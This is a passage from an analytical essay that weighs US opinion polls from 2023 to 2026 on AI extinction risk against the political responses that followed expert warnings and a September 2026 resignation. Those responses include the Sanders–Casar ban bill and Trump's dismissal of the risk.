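*Big bang, low bar* notes that the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament were discussing existential risk from AI before Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. It is harder to show that the warnings prompted these discussions, or that ministers would otherwise have done more about bias. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the related claim that talk of extinction drives investment in AI, and finds it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then led to more worry about extinction. ChatGPT could explain much of the ministers' interest too. A proper test would compare what governments spent money and legislated on before and after 2023,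 which is much harder than running an experiment that shows people headlines.

### What Americans thought before and after September 2026

Experts' silence can only have reassured people who would otherwise have been worried, and by 2025 a great many Americans were worried anyway.

YouGov asked 20,810 adults about extinction in April 2023, shortly before Hinton left Google. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) interviewed 1,770 adults in October 2025, and SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog post, reports their answers about the end of humanity. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran three months before Coxon resigned. Public First polled 2,064 adults for Politico the week after his resignation, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI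 could destroy humanity* (2026). Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed at the end of that month.

| Date | What the pollster asked about | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Concern about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% very or somewhat likely |
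| May–June 2026 | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| 13–15 September 2026 | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| Published 30 September 2026 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The table can't support SmarterArticles' conclusion that belief in the danger "rose on cue" after the employees spoke, because no two rows report answers to the same question. Someone who thinks AI probably won't destroy humanity can still call the risk moderate. If we count only the 17% who told Public First that destruction was "almost certain" and the 20% who saw a "significant" risk, the September figure drops to 37%. The June figure is also about half the one from the previous October, and it's hard to think of anything in between that would have calmed people down. Differences in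 wording and in who was asked can evidently change the results by more than ten points.

Even the most alarming poll figures on AI risk depend on asking about AI alone. When YouGov gave people in several Western countries a list of possible causes of human extinction, only 9% to 16% put robots or AI in their top three, while 53% to 65% chose nuclear war.

Repeating a poll question is a better way to measure change. In September, 53% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, barely changed from March. The question isn't about extinction, though, so concern about that could have shifted without affecting the answers. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45%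 to 44%. That survey may predate Coxon's resignation. Both groups had access to the same expert warnings, so something besides the warnings must explain why concern rose only among liberals.

The polls therefore limit how much experts' silence can have reassured the public. Nearly half of Americans were concerned in April 2023, before Hinton's warning and the one-sentence statement on extinction, although the pause letter had just been in the news. Polls can't rule out that more would have been concerned if researchers had spoken earlier. But some Americans are more pessimistic than the researchers. The median estimate in AI Impacts' latest survey, 10%, would reassure a person who thinks destruction is almost certain.

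Silence may have had more effect on how urgent the danger seemed. In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but didn't name AI. People take cues about urgency from how calm others are. In a 1968 experiment, Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Three quarters of those who were alone reported it, compared with one in ten of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. A voter who sees AI researchers going to work as usual might similarly decide that the danger can wait.

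SmarterArticles argues that nothing changed even after the insiders stopped looking calm, but its main evidence is from before then. It cites a protest of about 300 people in London in February 2026 and a Gallup survey from March. The survey measured 16 national worries, and AI wasn't one of them, so respondents couldn't choose it.

Listeners also have to believe the warning. About half of Americans told Public First that AI leaders who warn of extinction mean it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in those leaders. In the worked example, only worried people gave warnings. But someone who thinks an executive would warn of extinction whether or not he believed in it learns nothing from the warning. The public might find employees who resign and give up their shares more convincing, but neither poll, as reported, covered them.

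### How politicians responded

In Congress, the September warnings mostly helped people who had already decided to act. On 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and pause frontier development. They formally unveiled it on 23 September, according to SmarterArticles, with penalties modelled on those for illegal work on nuclear weapons. The warnings can't have prompted the bill, but they gave it a larger audience.

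On 15 September Sanders appeared at a forum in Washington with Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and technical experts and industry insiders. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes him as saying that Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties. He also complained that a handful of very rich people had made almost all the decisions about AI. So he blamed legislators and company owners for the lack of action, not researchers who had kept quiet. The same day Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, called for mandatory safeguards and a testing regime.

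Trump heard the warnings and rejected them. When a reporter asked him on 11 September whether he had concerns about extinction, he said he had none and was concerned about losing the AI race. SmarterArticles reports that he was soon calling such fears a hoax. According to InfoCom, he announced plans for an artificial intelligence force on 19 September. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was more cautious. She told the European Parliament that she would hold talks with the leading AI companies and work with other countries on testing models and on early warning.

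Either approach could claim public support. In Politico's poll, 48% of Americans agreed that AI was "good enough" and that companies should pause development, while 31% wanted them to continue. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that Trump's voters were almost evenly split, with 44% for a pause and 40% against. According to InfoCom, nearly half of Trump's voters thought the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two thirds of Americans favoured an immediate pause. Support may not have fallen since then, because the polls asked different questions. The institute, which campaigns for a pause, asked about one that would last until developers proved AI safe.

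Quinnipiac found that 47% of Americans wanted companies to slow the development of powerful AI systems, while 30% wanted them to stop until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans wanted a slower pace but also thought the country had to develop AI faster than China, so politicians can cite that poll to support either restraint or a race. More people agreed on a modest proposal, with 86% telling Quinnipiac that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down.

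Democrats will control Congress from January, but Trump can veto a ban like the one Sanders and Casar proposed. Even Grassley's whistleblower bill, which would require much less of the companies, was still pending eight weeks after Coxon resigned.
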